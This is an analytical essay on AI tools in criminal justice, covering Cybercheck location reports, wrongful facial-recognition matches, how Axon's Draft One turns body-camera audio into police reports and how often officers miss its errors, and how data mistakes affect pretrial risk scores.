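Prosecutors have offered the conclusions of software called Cybercheck as evidence. The company Global Intelligence sold Cybercheck reports that purported to place a suspect near a crime scene, using information from the internet. The company's founder, Adam Mosher, testified that there was no need to show how Cybercheck reached its conclusions because anyone with the right training could find the same public data. At the murder trial of Adarus Black in Summit County, Ohio, he said that a skilled investigator given a report would "come up with the exact same results", according to WIRED.

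The claim that anyone could reproduce the results was of very little use to the defence. A second investigator hired to test a report could not repeat the search without knowing where the first one had looked. Some reports also relied on a device's contact with a nearby wireless network, and records of such contacts normally stay on the device or the network's equipment, not on public websites.

The jury convicted Black, but no one can tell from the verdict how much the report mattered. In 2023 a New York judge excluded Cybercheck evidence in another case because prosecutors had not shown that it was reliable or well accepted. The same year, an Ohio judge blocked an analysis after Mosher refused to disclose the method. By April 2024, lawyers for two men accused of murder in Akron were also challenging Cybercheck. A defence lawyer could win by persuading a judge to insist on seeing how the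 company had arrived at a location, without having to prove the location wrong.

### Who becomes a known case

Most of the people on the ACLU's list could prove where they were, or at least that they lived far from the crime. Lipps, Reid, Richardson and Kimberlee Williams lived in other states, and Dillon lived at the opposite end of the same state. A false match would be much harder to expose if the man lived three streets from the robbery and had spent the evening alone. He would have no time card to support an alibi, the witness would have picked him out, and his lawyer might never learn about the software. If he pleaded guilty, the police would record the case as solved.

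A case also becomes known only if someone publicises it, usually a civil rights lawyer or a journalist. They have good reason to choose cases in which the person was clearly innocent and was detained for a long time, so the detention periods in the table are probably not typical. The list leaves out careful police work because a detective who checks a match and discards it gives nobody grounds to sue. The list therefore cannot show what share of matches are wrong or how often investigators rely on a match without checking it further.

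The list of known cases is also always out of date, because arrests can take years to become public. Police arrested Christopher Gatlin in St. Louis in August 2021, and his case became public in January 2025. Kimberlee Williams's June 2021 arrest did not become public until April 2026.

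## How report-drafting tools work and how often their output is wrong

The driver in the imaginary traffic stop was at the scene, so he has no alibi. If the police report wrongly includes an admission that the pills were his, he needs the recording to disprove it. Axon's Draft One is the best-documented tool that could put such an error into a report.

### From the recording to the draft

Suppose the officer says, "There's a bag of pills down there. Is that yours or his?" The driver says "yeah" after the first sentence, to show he is listening. A truck drowns out the words "or his", the driver shakes his head, and the passenger mutters, "Forgot that was there."

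According to EFF, Draft One uses the camera's audio and does not process the video. Axon's *Draft One User Guide* (2026) explains that the audio uploads automatically when the officer stops recording, and speech-recognition software transcribes it. The officer can ask for a draft five minutes later. The transcript does not capture silent gestures, such as a shake of the head. Axon advises officers to describe aloud what they see and to repeat what people tell them, since the camera picks up its wearer's voice best. Repeating an answer gives the other person a chance to object, but if the officer has misheard, the transcript will clearly record the officer's mistaken version.

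The microphone also picks up sounds unrelated to the incident. During a police call in Heber City, Utah, Disney's *The Princess and the Frog* was playing in the background, and the software produced a report in which the officer turned into a frog. SmarterArticles' *AI Police Reports and Fair Trials* (2026) calls this the safest error the technology can make, because nobody would approve such a report. The error would be harder to spot if the software included an argument from a television drama.

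The transcript is the next source of errors. *Auto-Drafting Police Reports from Noisy ASR Outputs* (Kulkarni, Yang et al., 2025), a paper mostly by Axon staff, lists traffic noise, radio chatter and people talking at once among the causes of errors in automatic speech recognition (ASR). In the driver's case, the software misses "or his" and puts the "yeah" after the question instead of before it. Draft One works only in English, so Axon tells officers who can translate to do so aloud. The report then contains the officer's translation of what a suspect said in Spanish, and a defence lawyer who wants to check it needs a translator as well as the recording.

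Some transcription systems use a language model to tidy up the text. Calder and colleagues cite research in which this step added errors, because the model had no extra training for the task. They also warn that a model's safeguards may remove swearing. The exact words can matter, for example when the charge is resisting an officer.

The software must also identify who is speaking. Kulkarni and colleagues acknowledge that it can assign part of one person's speech to another, especially when people talk at the same time. Here it assigns the passenger's remark to the driver, so in the transcript the officer asks, "Is that yours?" and the driver answers, "Yeah. Forgot that was there."

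Before the draft appears, the officer enters the type of incident, how serious the charge is and whether there was an arrest. Axon's default settings block drafts for felonies and for any incident with an arrest, which would include the driver's, but a department can switch the block off. An officer can also get around the block by changing the answers, although the audit trail, a stored record of who used the tool and how, will show the change. The officer then chooses a length, from about 200 to 800 words, and can type or dictate extra details.

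A language model combines the transcript with those details, following instructions written by Axon. It might produce this: "I asked the driver if the bag was his. He admitted that it was and stated that he had forgotten it was there." This is a reasonable summary of the transcript, and the model added only the word "admitted", but that word turns the driver's polite listening into a confession. In 2025, EFF asked whether the software might treat a "yeah" that only shows someone is listening as a confession.

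A sample draft in Axon's *Comparing quality between Officer-only and Draft One report narratives* describes a driver who "acknowledged the infraction and expressed unawareness of the speed limit". The document does not quote the driver's words. A driver who says they did not know the limit may be admitting that they broke it, or just making conversation with the officer.

The software leaves a blank marked INSERT where the transcript lacks something a report should contain. One blank in the sample is for how the officer measured the speed. The design is sensible, but it works only for gaps that are visible in the transcript. The exchange about the pills looks complete, so the software would probably leave no blank for the driver's shake of the head.

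### The officer's edits and signature

The officer must address every blank before submitting the report. A department can also turn on a setting that inserts absurd sentences into the draft, such as one about a spy ring of "highly trained squirrels", and blocks submission until the officer removes them. Another setting requires or recommends that the officer change at least 10%, 20%, 30% or 40% of the words. Deleting or moving words counts as changing them.

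These settings give officers a reason to read the draft but not to play the recording. An officer could remove every planted error, reorder a few sentences and leave the false admission unchanged. According to EFF, Axon told police in Frederick, Colorado, that a bug had let officers bypass the safeguards at least three times.

Draft One displays the transcript beside the draft, which is convenient but can mislead. If the officer checks the admission against the transcript, it will seem correct, because the mistake is in both. The officer would have to play the recording to find it. Under Axon's default permissions, people in a newly created user role can generate drafts from transcripts but cannot play the recordings, so they have no way to check the drafts for such mistakes. Departments presumably change this setting for patrol officers.

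Finally, the officer types their name under a statement that they have reviewed the report and are willing to testify that it is accurate. In departments that use another company's records system, the officer then copies the text into that system, though they can copy up to half of the draft in short pieces before the statement appears. The signature makes the officer responsible for the report but does not record what they checked.

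### What Draft One keeps

As Stanley pointed out, Draft One did not originally save the first draft. EFF's July 2025 investigation, based on police records from several agencies and Axon's manuals, found that the tool did not save later versions either.

Police in Lafayette, Indiana, one of the customers Axon promotes most, told EFF that they could not list the reports they had made with Draft One. The sheriff's office in Palm Beach County, Florida, found more than 3,000 from about four months because each contained a disclosure that staff could search for. When police in Frederick struggled with a journalist's request for such reports, Axon exported a list from its own internal data.

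Axon has since added a way to keep drafts. The contents page of its *Draft One User Guide* (2025) has no section on this, but in release notes for the end of that year, Axon (2025) announced that police could now retain the original draft. It attributed the change to new legislation (California's law is one example). The feature is available only to state and local police in the United States. In a newsletter, Axon (2025) also introduced reports that show how many drafts each officer has generated and used.

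Draft retention is off by default. Axon says this avoids storing drafts automatically before a department has updated its policies. So a department may still have no saved drafts if no law requires it to keep them.

If the department has turned on draft retention, the driver's lawyer can compare the first draft with the signed report and see that the admission was already in the draft. The transcript would then show how it got there. In other cases the origin could remain unclear, because Draft One does not store the details that an officer types or dictates beforehand. The audit trail shows only that the officer supplied some. If an admission appears in the draft but not in the transcript, the stored material would not show whether the language model invented it or the officer supplied it.

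Draft One does not save the officer's successive edits, and departments can have drafts deleted along with the recordings they came from. If a department keeps its reports longer than its recordings, someone who challenges a report years later might have nothing to compare it with.

### False drafts and a trial in Alaska

Only a few false drafts are publicly known. Besides the frog report, one in King County, Washington, placed an officer at a scene where he had not been. Calder and colleagues describe a third, from a Hertfordshire police trial of a tool that turns interviews into witness statements. One statement included the words "she is a woman of average height and brown hair", although the witness had not described the woman.

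The Hertfordshire example is more worrying than the frog because it is so ordinary. Such a description fits many people, so it could seem to support a witness's identification of a suspect. The witness might also sign it without noticing the error, since nothing in it sounds wrong.

Calder and colleagues set out to find every way in which such tools could affect a criminal case in England and Wales. They identified 15 policing tasks that language models could do, 17 risks and 42 examples of possible effects. They don't report how often things go wrong, but they do show that errors can damage the prosecution as well as the accused. Even if police remove an invented detail, they should still include the earlier draft in the list of unused material they prepare for disclosure. The defence could then use that draft to suggest that the witness had changed their story. And if a language model makes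 two officers' statements almost identical, a defence lawyer may suggest that the officers colluded.

Police in Anchorage, Alaska, tried Draft One for three months and decided not to keep it. EFF reports that the department did not get the significant time savings it had hoped for, because officers had to review the drafts and add things they had seen but not mentioned aloud. Officers surveyed by Kulkarni and colleagues estimated that the software saved them about 22 minutes per report, or 42% of the usual writing time. The two results may differ because the surveyed officers were estimating their own savings, or because some departments review drafts more thoroughly than others. Time saved is a poor guide to accuracy, since officers can finish faster by not checking the draft.

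### A test on 27 British recordings

The most detailed recent measurements come from systems that police do not use. Mustafa and Husain (2026), in *From Weapons to Events*, tested four experimental systems that analyse body-camera video as well as sound. They used 27 published recordings, totalling 118 minutes, from 16 British police forces. Each system had to transcribe the speech and label every speaker as an officer, a member of the public or someone else. It also had to list events, such as handcuffing or Taser use, with their start and end times.

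Two people prepared the correct answers by reviewing and correcting transcripts and event lists that other AI models had produced. A separate model then judged whether the recording supported each event that a system reported. Its judgements matched those of human reviewers on 96 of the 100 events that Mustafa and Husain compared.

| System | Word error rate | Remarks missed or given to the wrong speaker | Reported events not supported by the recording |
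|---|---|---|---|
| Mustafa and Husain's own system | 5.7% | 27.7% | 13.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7.9% | 30.8% | 14.2% |
| Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus | 12.5% | 36.2% | 21.7% |
| Nemotron 3 Nano Omni | 13.7% | 47.6% | 29.5% |

All four systems were much better at recognising words than at identifying who said them. The best system got about one word in 18 wrong, but it missed or misattributed more than a quarter of the remarks. In the driver's case, such a system would probably get the words "forgot that was there" right but could easily attribute them to the wrong man.

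The best system's figure of 13.6% covers both invented events and events that the judging model rejected because they were only partly right, impossible to confirm or duplicates of other events. Of the 25 events that the human reviewers rejected, 15 had no support. The judging model accepted only one of those 25, but with so few examples, its true rate of wrongly accepting events could be as high as one in five.

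Results were worse on noisy or long recordings. Mustafa and Husain scored event detection out of 100, combining the share of reported events that were right with the share of real events the system found. Their own system scored 63.1 overall but 49.7 on three recordings dominated by shouting or crowd noise. It scored 68.3 on recordings shorter than two minutes and 53.0 on those longer than five. The longest recording lasted less than 16 minutes, so the test is weak evidence of how the system would perform on a 45-minute traffic stop.

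The set is small and far from typical. News outlets had published 24 of the 27 recordings, many of which show violence or a disputed use of force, and editing may have made them harder to follow. A quiet roadside conversation might well produce fewer errors. But the AI models' training data may have included the footage or news reports about it, which would make their results look too good. Each system ran only once, and newer models may do better. Mustafa and Husain warn that the results do not show how reliable such systems would be in practice.

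These percentages are therefore not error rates for Draft One, which does not look for events in video and whose drafts go to an officer for editing. The results for speakers are the most relevant, because Draft One also has to work out who is talking on a body-camera recording. This may be easier for Draft One, since the officer's voice is usually the clearest. Kulkarni and colleagues mention speaker errors in their system but do not give a rate.

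### Axon's quality study

Axon has tested the quality of Draft One reports without checking them against recordings. It selected 59 narratives that officers had written alone and 59 that they had edited from Draft One drafts. Twenty-four outside experts in law enforcement, criminal law, or equity and inclusion each read ten narratives without knowing which ones had started as Draft One drafts. Two experts reviewed each narrative, scoring it from 1 to 5 for completeness, neutrality, objectivity, terminology and coherence.

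The Draft One narratives scored higher than those written by officers alone on terminology (4.20 against 3.97) and coherence (4.05 against 3.75), and about the same on the other three measures. Axon describes both differences as statistically significant. If there were no real difference, gaps at least this large would occur by chance about 3% of the time for terminology and 2% for coherence. But making five comparisons raises the chance that at least one will appear significant by luck, and neither difference would be significant under a common correction for this.

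More seriously, the scores measure only the quality of the writing. A reader without the recording can see that a narrative is clear, but cannot tell whether the driver admitted anything. The false admission would probably score well on all five measures, since it is complete, neutral in tone and grammatical. Axon says that careful calibration of the software "ensures that the generated narratives remain factual and reliable", but the study did not test this claim.

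Kulkarni and colleagues report the same scores but attribute them to 113 pairs of reports. Each group had only 59 reports, and Axon does not describe them as pairs covering the same incidents. The figure of 113 is probably the number of ratings.

### Whether recordings correct memory and bias

Draft One can be defended without the quality study. An officer who writes a report at the end of a shift relies on memory, which fades and tends to favour the officer's own view of events. A recording preserves what people said, including remarks helpful to the suspect that an officer might forget or leave out. If the transcript had been accurate, the draft could have included the passenger's "Forgot that was there", which an officer convinced of the driver's guilt might have ignored.

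Axon has also tried to keep the officer's assumptions out of the draft. Kulkarni and colleagues write that the language model does not receive the incident type or the seriousness of the charge, so that the draft reflects only the transcript. In the quality study, Axon counted very active words about suspects, such as "run" rather than "walk" or "sit". Draft One narratives scored 0.76 on this measure, and officers' own narratives scored 1.9. Axon suggests the calmer wording may better support the presumption of innocence.

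This is a good argument for using recordings, at least where the dispute is about what someone said, but a weaker one for using them to draft reports. An officer could get much of the same benefit by writing the report from memory and then watching the video before signing it, which would also preserve the officer's independent account.

The calmer language may also result from missing information. Software that works from sound alone will often miss that a suspect ran, because running is something an officer sees. If the suspect did run, a report that leaves it out is less accurate, even if its tone is fairer. Axon did not check which explanation was right.

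The officer's views can still enter the draft in other ways. Draft One now works the officer's notes into the text, and in departments with Axon's records system it also uses whatever the officer has already entered elsewhere in the report. If those entries name the driver as the suspect, the software starts with that label as well as the recording. Officers who follow Axon's advice to narrate aloud also add their interpretation to the recording. If the officer says "he's reaching for something" when the driver is only undoing his seat belt, the transcript will contain the claim and the draft may repeat it as fact.

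Speech recognition can also introduce bias. Mustafa and Husain cite research showing that its errors differ between groups of speakers. Police reports would be more likely to misquote people whose speech the software transcribes poorly. Mustafa and Husain did not label the speakers in their recordings by race or other characteristics, so their test cannot show whether this happens with body-camera footage.

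### The missing error rate

Nobody appears to have published the most important figure, which is how many signed AI-assisted reports contain a material error when checked against the footage. That figure would mean little without the same one for reports that officers write alone. Mustafa and Husain note that studies of AI tools for body-camera recordings have looked at whether officers use the tools and how much time the tools save, but none checked whether the events in the output appear in the recording.

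Axon may have part of the answer. Axon's *FAQ* (2025) describes a project in which a language model compares drafts with the reports that officers finally submit and summarises the changes, for departments that share data with the company. The stated aim is to learn how accurate the drafts are. Published results would be useful, but the changes would include additions that correct nothing, such as the serial number of a stolen bicycle, and the comparison would miss any error that an officer did not notice, such as the false admission if it were signed unchanged.

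A proper study would randomly sample reports written with and without the tool from the same department and match them by type of incident. Ideally, officers would be randomly assigned beforehand to use the tool or not. Independent reviewers would then watch the footage and list the material errors in each report, without knowing whether the officer had used the tool. If the department had kept the first drafts, the reviewers could check those too. The errors in the drafts would give an estimate of *e* in the three-check model, and the share that remained in the signed reports would give an estimate of *s*.

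Checking a report against the footage would settle most questions about who said what, though the footage shows events from the officer's side and misses whatever happened out of view.

Such a study would have to be much larger than Axon's. Even if reviewers had checked all 59 Draft One narratives against recordings and found no errors, the true error rate could still have been as high as 5%. To distinguish reliably between error rates of 5% and 2.5%, researchers would need about 900 reports of each kind. With 45 minutes of footage per report, one reviewer working full time would need 1,350 hours, or about eight months, to watch it all once. Palm Beach County alone produced more than enough Draft One reports for such a study in about four months.

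## Experiments on whether officers, supervisors and readers catch the errors

The officer who signs an AI-assisted report is the first person supposed to catch its errors, including the false admission in the report on the driver. The officer may instead accept the machine's output without checking it enough, a tendency called automation bias. Nobody appears to have followed AI drafts from the officer to the courtroom, but researchers have tested several of the steps.

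### The Manchester trial

The first randomised trial of Draft One, reported in *No Man's Hand* (Adams, Barter and colleagues, 2024), measured speed. It randomly assigned 85 willing patrol officers in Manchester, New Hampshire, either to use Draft One after a 17-minute training video (42 officers) or to write as usual (43 officers). For 755 reports, the trial measured the time from opening the report in the records system to submitting it for review.

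They found no statistically significant difference, but the precision of the estimates depends heavily on the treatment of very long reports.

| Reports included | Number | Estimated effect of Draft One | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 755 | 30 minutes faster | 107 faster to 48 slower |
| All but the longest 5% | 717 | 3 minutes slower | 4 faster to 10 slower |
| Under four hours | 732 | 2 minutes slower | 6 faster to 10 slower |
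| Under one hour | 496 | 0.4 minutes slower | 3 faster to 4 slower |

The first row is the analysis the researchers had committed to in advance, which is too imprecise to be much use. They had expected reports to take about 55 minutes on average, but some seem to have stayed open for many hours, perhaps because officers finished them on a later shift. The other rows are more precise, although leaving out long reports could hide an effect on those reports. A further analysis kept all 755 reports and used logarithms to reduce the influence of the longest. Its result is compatible with anything from 20% faster to 20% slower.

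That is enough to reject the 82% time saving that Axon publicised by quoting an officer whose department was testing the tool. It does not rule out a saving of a few minutes. Departments' own figures often show much larger savings. KQED reports that police in Fort Collins, Colorado, found that reports took an average of 8 minutes with Draft One and 23 minutes without it. But the reports were not randomly assigned to the software, so officers may have used it for simpler incidents.

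The trial did not measure accuracy. Officers may have used the typing time they saved to correct the draft, which would benefit the driver. Adams and colleagues suggest less encouraging explanations for the result. Many officers already use stock text for common incidents, and much of the work is entering details of people and property, which Draft One does not do. The timestamps do not show whether an officer compared every line with the recording or spent 20 minutes logging seized drugs.

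*Writing at the speed of hype* (Boehme, Adams and colleagues, 2025) surveyed the department's officers and supervisors after the trial. Of the officers who had used the tool, 48% said it saved them time. Adams says in *Just Letting AI Write Your Reports*, an episode of the Just Science podcast, that the data show they were wrong. This slightly overstates the result, because the trial compared group averages, and some officers could have saved time while others lost it. But officers who had used the tool did not rate its usefulness, speed or quality significantly differently from those who had not. Many of these opinions probably came from expectations, so an officer's confidence in a draft may also be a poor guide to its accuracy.

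### Blind reviews by 92 supervisors

The Manchester supervisors also thought that reports had noticeably improved, but they had kept the list of officers trained on Draft One, so they could have expected those officers' reports to improve.

In a later experiment, Adams and other researchers had reviewers evaluate reports without knowing which ones officers had written with AI. The 92 reviewers came from police departments across the United States. All were sergeants or above, and they had been responsible for approving reports for an average of 21.8 years. They made 354 evaluations of 80 reports from the trial. According to the ACLU, 20 of the 80 had started as Draft One drafts.

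The reviewers found no reliable difference in overall quality. They rated the AI-assisted reports lower on accuracy (*p* = 0.038), and Adams told the ACLU that the estimated effect would move a report from about the 50th percentile to the 36th. That would be a substantial drop, but the evidence for it is fairly weak because the researchers tested six ratings. If there were no real differences and the ratings were independent, the chance of at least one *p*-value this low would still be about 21%.

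All six ratings were lower for the AI-assisted reports. The researchers calculate that six results in the same direction would occur by chance only about 3% of the time. That calculation also treats the ratings as independent, but a reviewer who dislikes a report will tend to mark it down on everything. Axon's finding that Draft One reports are more coherent has a similar weakness. The Manchester reports at least came from a randomised trial that Axon did not run.

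The reviewers, like Axon's, rated their impressions of each report rather than counting its errors. The reports also came from a single department.

The reviewers approved only about 22% of the reports, whether or not AI had helped to write them. That rate matches earlier estimates of how often real reports pass at the first attempt. If the evaluations were spread evenly, only about 88 concerned AI-assisted reports, so the experiment could have missed a true difference of ten percentage points. The ACLU concludes that AI quality does not fool experienced police managers. That is hard to reconcile with the approval rates, since managers who recognised a serious accuracy problem would presumably have rejected more of the AI-assisted reports.

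Reviewers showed the same pattern on completeness, rating the AI-assisted reports as less complete but approving them just as often. A draft made only from a transcript leaves out what the officer saw but nobody said. In the driver's case, a supervisor might feel that the report lacked detail but have no reason to suspect that the driver had shaken his head.

When the researchers asked which reports had used AI, the reviewers did no better than chance. Supervisors therefore cannot give AI-assisted reports extra attention unless something identifies them. Marketplace's *Police departments are quietly disabling safeguards for AI-generated reports* (September 2025) covered documents showing that agencies had turned off the features that identify these reports.

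### Tests with planted errors

Researchers can put known errors into a report and count how many a reader finds. In a 2025 project at Carnegie Mellon University, researchers gave experienced police officers prewritten reports containing invented content, omissions and events in the wrong order, and asked the officers to correct them. The project's organiser says in the memo for the Federation of American Scientists that the officers missed many of the problems. One error they missed was a false statement that a suspect was holding a knife when police encountered him.

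This is the most direct evidence that officers overlook serious errors, but the memo does not report how many officers took part or what share of the errors they missed. The officers had no training in editing AI text and were correcting prepared reports in a university exercise. An officer who had met the suspect might have remembered that there was no knife.

Other professionals miss such errors too. *The Role of Human Creativity in the Presence of AI Creativity Tools at Work* (2025), a study of journalists who used AI to turn articles into short video scripts, reports that AI had introduced four of the six major errors left in the scripts. One journalist had kept a meaningless phrase about "training railings" and explained, "The AI said it; I thought it was a thing." The test was small, and because it counted only the errors that remained, it cannot show what share the journalists had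 caught.

The evidence on lawyers comes mainly from real filings. *Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) found more than 1,000 court filings that someone had signed or submitted with invented citations in them. Liu and colleagues also tested whether AI could do the checking, using 1,300 excerpts from legal briefs to which they had added errors. The best of five models, GPT-5, found 84.4% of the errors when it could search for sources. Its combined score for finding errors and avoiding false alarms was 55.0%, which implies that roughly six in ten of its warnings were wrong. They found that even the best systems struggled without access to commercial legal databases. Newer models may do much better, but a public defender with 52 minutes per client would still have to look into each warning.

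None of these studies isolates automation bias. People also miss errors in their own writing and in text written by other people. A direct test would give all participants the same flawed police report and tell only half of them that software had written it. If that half missed more errors, the label would explain the difference.

Reviewers can also do better with AI than without it. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) describes an experiment on debt claims in which the person sued has not responded, so the court may rule for the creditor without hearing the other side. Reviewers checked whether each claim met a list of legal requirements. An AI assistant that cited passages in the documents improved their accuracy by 6.0% and cut their time by more than 25%. They made 62% fewer errors on one requirement about the balance owed.

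The assistant in the experiment directed reviewers to original documents, whereas Draft One puts a transcript beside the draft. A tool that linked the words "he admitted" to the relevant ten seconds of the recording would be closer to that assistant. The officer could then hear that the driver said "yeah" before the question.

### Whether a draft changes what people remember

Stanley warns that an officer who reads the false admission in a draft may come to remember hearing it. Cross-examination can expose a lie or a weak memory, but it is much less effective against a sincere memory that came from the draft.

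Stanley therefore argues that officers should record their own account before they see a video or an AI draft. An officer notices things that a body camera misses, such as whether somebody seemed hostile or frightened, and may forget them after reading a confidently worded draft. Stanley also points out that a draft can include background speech that the officer never heard. The officer might later use that speech to justify a search or arrest, even though the legal test is what the officer knew at the time.

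Murphy and O'Brien describe an Oklahoma City sergeant whose AI draft included the colour of a car, a detail he did not remember hearing. If he later testified to the colour, neither he nor the defence could easily tell whether he was remembering the incident or the draft. The problem is difficult to avoid because including the detail probably made the report better.

The best experimental evidence comes from *Reducing the impact of AI-generated misinformation on memory and perception* (Spearing, Garreffa and colleagues, 2026). Its 432 participants read an accurate summary of a domestic-violence incident. A day later, they read an AI-generated report that was either accurate or contained false details, then took memory tests and gave their views of the incident. The false details significantly impaired their memory and influenced their views. The effect was stronger among people who identified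 strongly with police.

The experiment also tested two safeguards: looking for errors in the report and watching the body-camera footage. Spearing and colleagues call these "largely effective" in the journal article's abstract but report only "partial protection" in a conference summary, *Can Current Safeguards Protect Against Misinformation In an AI-Generated Police-Incident Report?* (2026). Either way, some false information could still affect people who used the safeguards.

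This experiment supports an important step in Stanley's argument, that a false AI report can change what a reader remembers. It is weaker evidence about the officer at the traffic stop, because the participants had only read about the incident. Someone who was there might have a stronger memory, or a patchy one if the encounter was frightening. The experiment also lasted about a day, while a case can take a year to reach trial. The participants were more like prosecutors, who read one document after another about events they never saw.

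Adams also claims on the podcast that officers who review a draft will remember less than officers who write the report themselves. He compares this to asking a sergeant to recall, a year later, a report the sergeant wrote and one somebody else wrote. The comparison isn't an experiment on police, though most people would agree with it. Christian Quinn, a former deputy police chief on the same podcast, fears hearing an officer testify, "I don't know, the AI wrote that, I signed it." For the driver, that answer would be better than a confident false memory, because the jury would know to distrust the report.

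An officer's memory can also be altered without AI, by a colleague's account or by the footage, which some officers already watch before they write. The recording limits the damage because the defence can play it to the jury whatever the officer remembers. It helps least with things the camera missed, such as when the officer first saw the pills.

According to EFF's account of Draft One, in the final check the officer confirms having made any edits needed to keep the report consistent with the officer's recollection. If the draft has already changed that recollection, the officer can truthfully confirm this even if the report is wrong.

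### Ways to make review work

Human review may still be useful despite these results. Spearing and colleagues found that people resisted false details much better when they looked for errors or watched the footage, and most of the officers in these studies had little or no training in finding AI mistakes. A department could train its reviewers and require them to check each report against the footage before signing it.

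Drafting could start with officers recording their own account. Adams recommends that they begin with an outline, handwritten notes or a spoken summary, let the language model turn this into prose, and then edit every sentence. Stanley, who opposes AI drafting from body-camera audio, is more open to software that transcribes and tidies an officer's dictated account if the department keeps the dictation. The defence could then compare what the officer remembered with the report.

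Writing a statement during an interview can also show an officer where to ask for more detail. One officer made this point in *An Evaluation of the Pilot Application of Artificial Intelligence* (Walley and Glasspoole-Bird, 2025), adding that the AI draft appears only after the interview has ended. The study interviewed officers in the Hertfordshire pilot who had tested the witness-statement tool on video calls with victims of domestic abuse. Others said the tool let them listen better because they no longer had to type, and an officer with dyslexia found it especially helpful.

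In Hertfordshire, the witness checks the draft after the officer has checked and approved it. The witness may still miss errors, assuming that an unfamiliar word is simply how police write. One draft used "insidious", which the witness had not said. A manager or other colleague less involved in the pilot warned that people easily stop checking once they rely on a tool.

Watching the footage would catch most false quotations, but it takes time. Officers told Kulkarni and colleagues that they saved about 22 minutes per report, less than half the time the driver's officer would need to watch a 45-minute recording. In Hertfordshire, additional checks offset some of the gains, and according to Adams, the evaluation found an increase of 18.5 minutes per incident. The pilot was not randomised and tested an early version of the tool. Still, departments that buy such software to save time have a reason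 to resist the checks that would make it safer.

Draft One's forced edits take less time, but Spearing and colleagues tested looking for errors, which is a different task from rewording a draft. Warnings have mixed results as well. In a Boston University experiment described in Scientific American, students used ChatGPT after a warning about its weaknesses. They checked its summaries of academic sources significantly more often, but not its answers to maths problems. Some said they trusted AI with maths, and some blamed the time limit. Officers who trust transcription software may likewise ignore a general warning about AI.

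Requiring a minimum time before signing would stop officers from approving a draft within seconds, and it would be easy to enforce. But officers could wait without checking the draft, and none of these experiments tested such a rule. It would be more useful to tie the wait to playing the relevant parts of the recording than to only keep the draft on the screen.

Planted errors are more promising because they could measure how well officers check. Suppose a department plants 200 realistic errors in drafts and its officers remove 150, or 75%. If they also correct 60 real errors in the same drafts, the drafts probably contained about 80 real errors, and about 20 remain. In the three-check model, the estimate for *s*, the chance that the signer misses an error, would be 25%.

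The estimate works only if the planted errors are as hard to notice as the real ones. If they are too obvious, *s* will look smaller than it is. According to the Federation of American Scientists' memo, Axon's inserted errors may be too unlike real ones, though this needs testing. Realistic errors are also risky, because before the report reached a prosecutor, the software would have to remove any that the officer missed. Even of the harmless version, Stanley quotes Axon's chief executive as saying that "most agencies are saying no, they wouldn't use it".

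Regular audits would avoid that risk. According to the memo, police in Boulder, Colorado, tried comparing AI-generated reports with video footage every month. An audit of a random sample can find errors that both the officer and the supervisor missed, and show which officers need more training. The department can also use the audit to correct individual reports, if it tells the prosecutor and the defence what it found.

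Limiting who uses the tool, and for which offences, can reduce the harm while departments learn how well their officers check its output. Officers in Hertfordshire thought only experienced colleagues should use their tool, and one suggested a minimum of two years' service. The memo recommends starting with a few officers and low-risk reports, such as traffic incidents, and expanding only after an assessment. A better first choice would be incidents in which nobody faces arrest or a charge, because minor charges often get no other check. Axon's default settings come close to this, but its executives said in 2024 that most departments using Draft One used it for all incidents.

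## Risk scores: how errors enter them and how judges use them

An officer can check an AI-drafted report against the recording, but with a risk score the judge and the defence can check only the facts that went into it and, if the formula is public, the arithmetic.

### Adding up the points

The Public Safety Assessment (PSA), a popular American pretrial score, has a public formula. The foundation Arnold Ventures developed it, and Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research's *Public Safety Assessment* (2020) lists all the points it assigns. Staff look up nine facts about the defendant's age, current charge and court record. Software turns these into two scores from 1 to 6, one for the risk of missing a court hearing and one for the risk of a new arrest. It also flags the defendant if their points for the risk of a new violent arrest reach a set threshold. The formula does not use race or gender.

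The designers worked out the points from about 750,000 past cases, according to Albright's *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (2025). Dyevre and Shahvaroughi's *Man and Machine* (2026), a review of research on AI and judges, reports that the designers appear to have used an ordinary statistical method and rounded the results to whole numbers. Most risk scores that courts use come from similar methods, not machine learning.

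Suppose the driver from the traffic stop is 25. He has one misdemeanour conviction, has never served a jail sentence, and missed one court hearing last year. The court's database also lists an old shoplifting charge as pending, although the prosecutor dropped it.

| Fact about the driver | Points for missing court | Points for a new arrest | Points towards the violence flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 23 or older | Not used | 0 | Not used |
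| Current charge is not violent | Not used | Not used | 0 |
| One misdemeanour conviction | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| One missed hearing in the past two years | 2 | 1 | Not used |
| No earlier jail sentence | Not used | 0 | Not used |
| Total from the correct record | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Score from the correct record | 4 out of 6 | 2 out of 6 | No flag |
| Dropped charge listed as pending | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Total with the mistake | 4 | 5 | 2 |
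| Score with the mistake | 4 out of 6 | 4 out of 6 | No flag |

The outdated entry doubles the driver's score for a new arrest. His score for missing court stays the same, because totals of 3 and 4 both convert to a score of 4. If the missed hearing were the mistake instead, correcting it would cut his score for missing court from 4 to 2 and leave the score for a new arrest at 2.

A lawyer who has the printout and knows the driver's real history can work this out in a few minutes. Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research's *PSA Requirements* (2022) tells courts to show every factor on the report, to check regularly that staff score the PSA accurately, and never to calculate it by hand. Software prevents addition errors, but it doesn't correct a wrong entry in the database.

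Each place writes its own table that turns the scores into a recommendation to the judge, such as release with phone check-ins. Two counties could therefore recommend different things for the same driver.

### Wrong facts and inflated charges

The current charge can be wrong too. Police choose the charges when they book someone into jail, and a prosecutor may drop or reduce them a day or two later. In San Francisco, staff prepared the PSA within 24 hours of booking, before the prosecutor had decided what to charge, so they used the police's charges.

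In *The impact of overbooking on a pre-trial risk assessment tool* (2020), Lum, Boudin and Price measured how booking charges that did not lead to a conviction affected the tool's recommendations. They used PSA reports that the city's public defender, Boudin's employer at the time, had saved during a pilot in 2016 and 2017. After matching 1,916 reports to court records, they wrote code that reproduced the original recommendation in 97.4% of cases. For each case in which all the charges had been resolved, they ran the code once with the booking charges and once with only the charges that led to a conviction.

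The booking charges produced a stricter recommendation in 27.4% of cases and added the violence flag in 10.9%. They did not affect the two six-point scores, which do not depend on the current charge. The stricter recommendations came from rules that combined the scores with the charges. A booking for robbery or any of ten other offences led automatically to "release not recommended", and a booking for arson or certain other offences raised the recommendation by one level.

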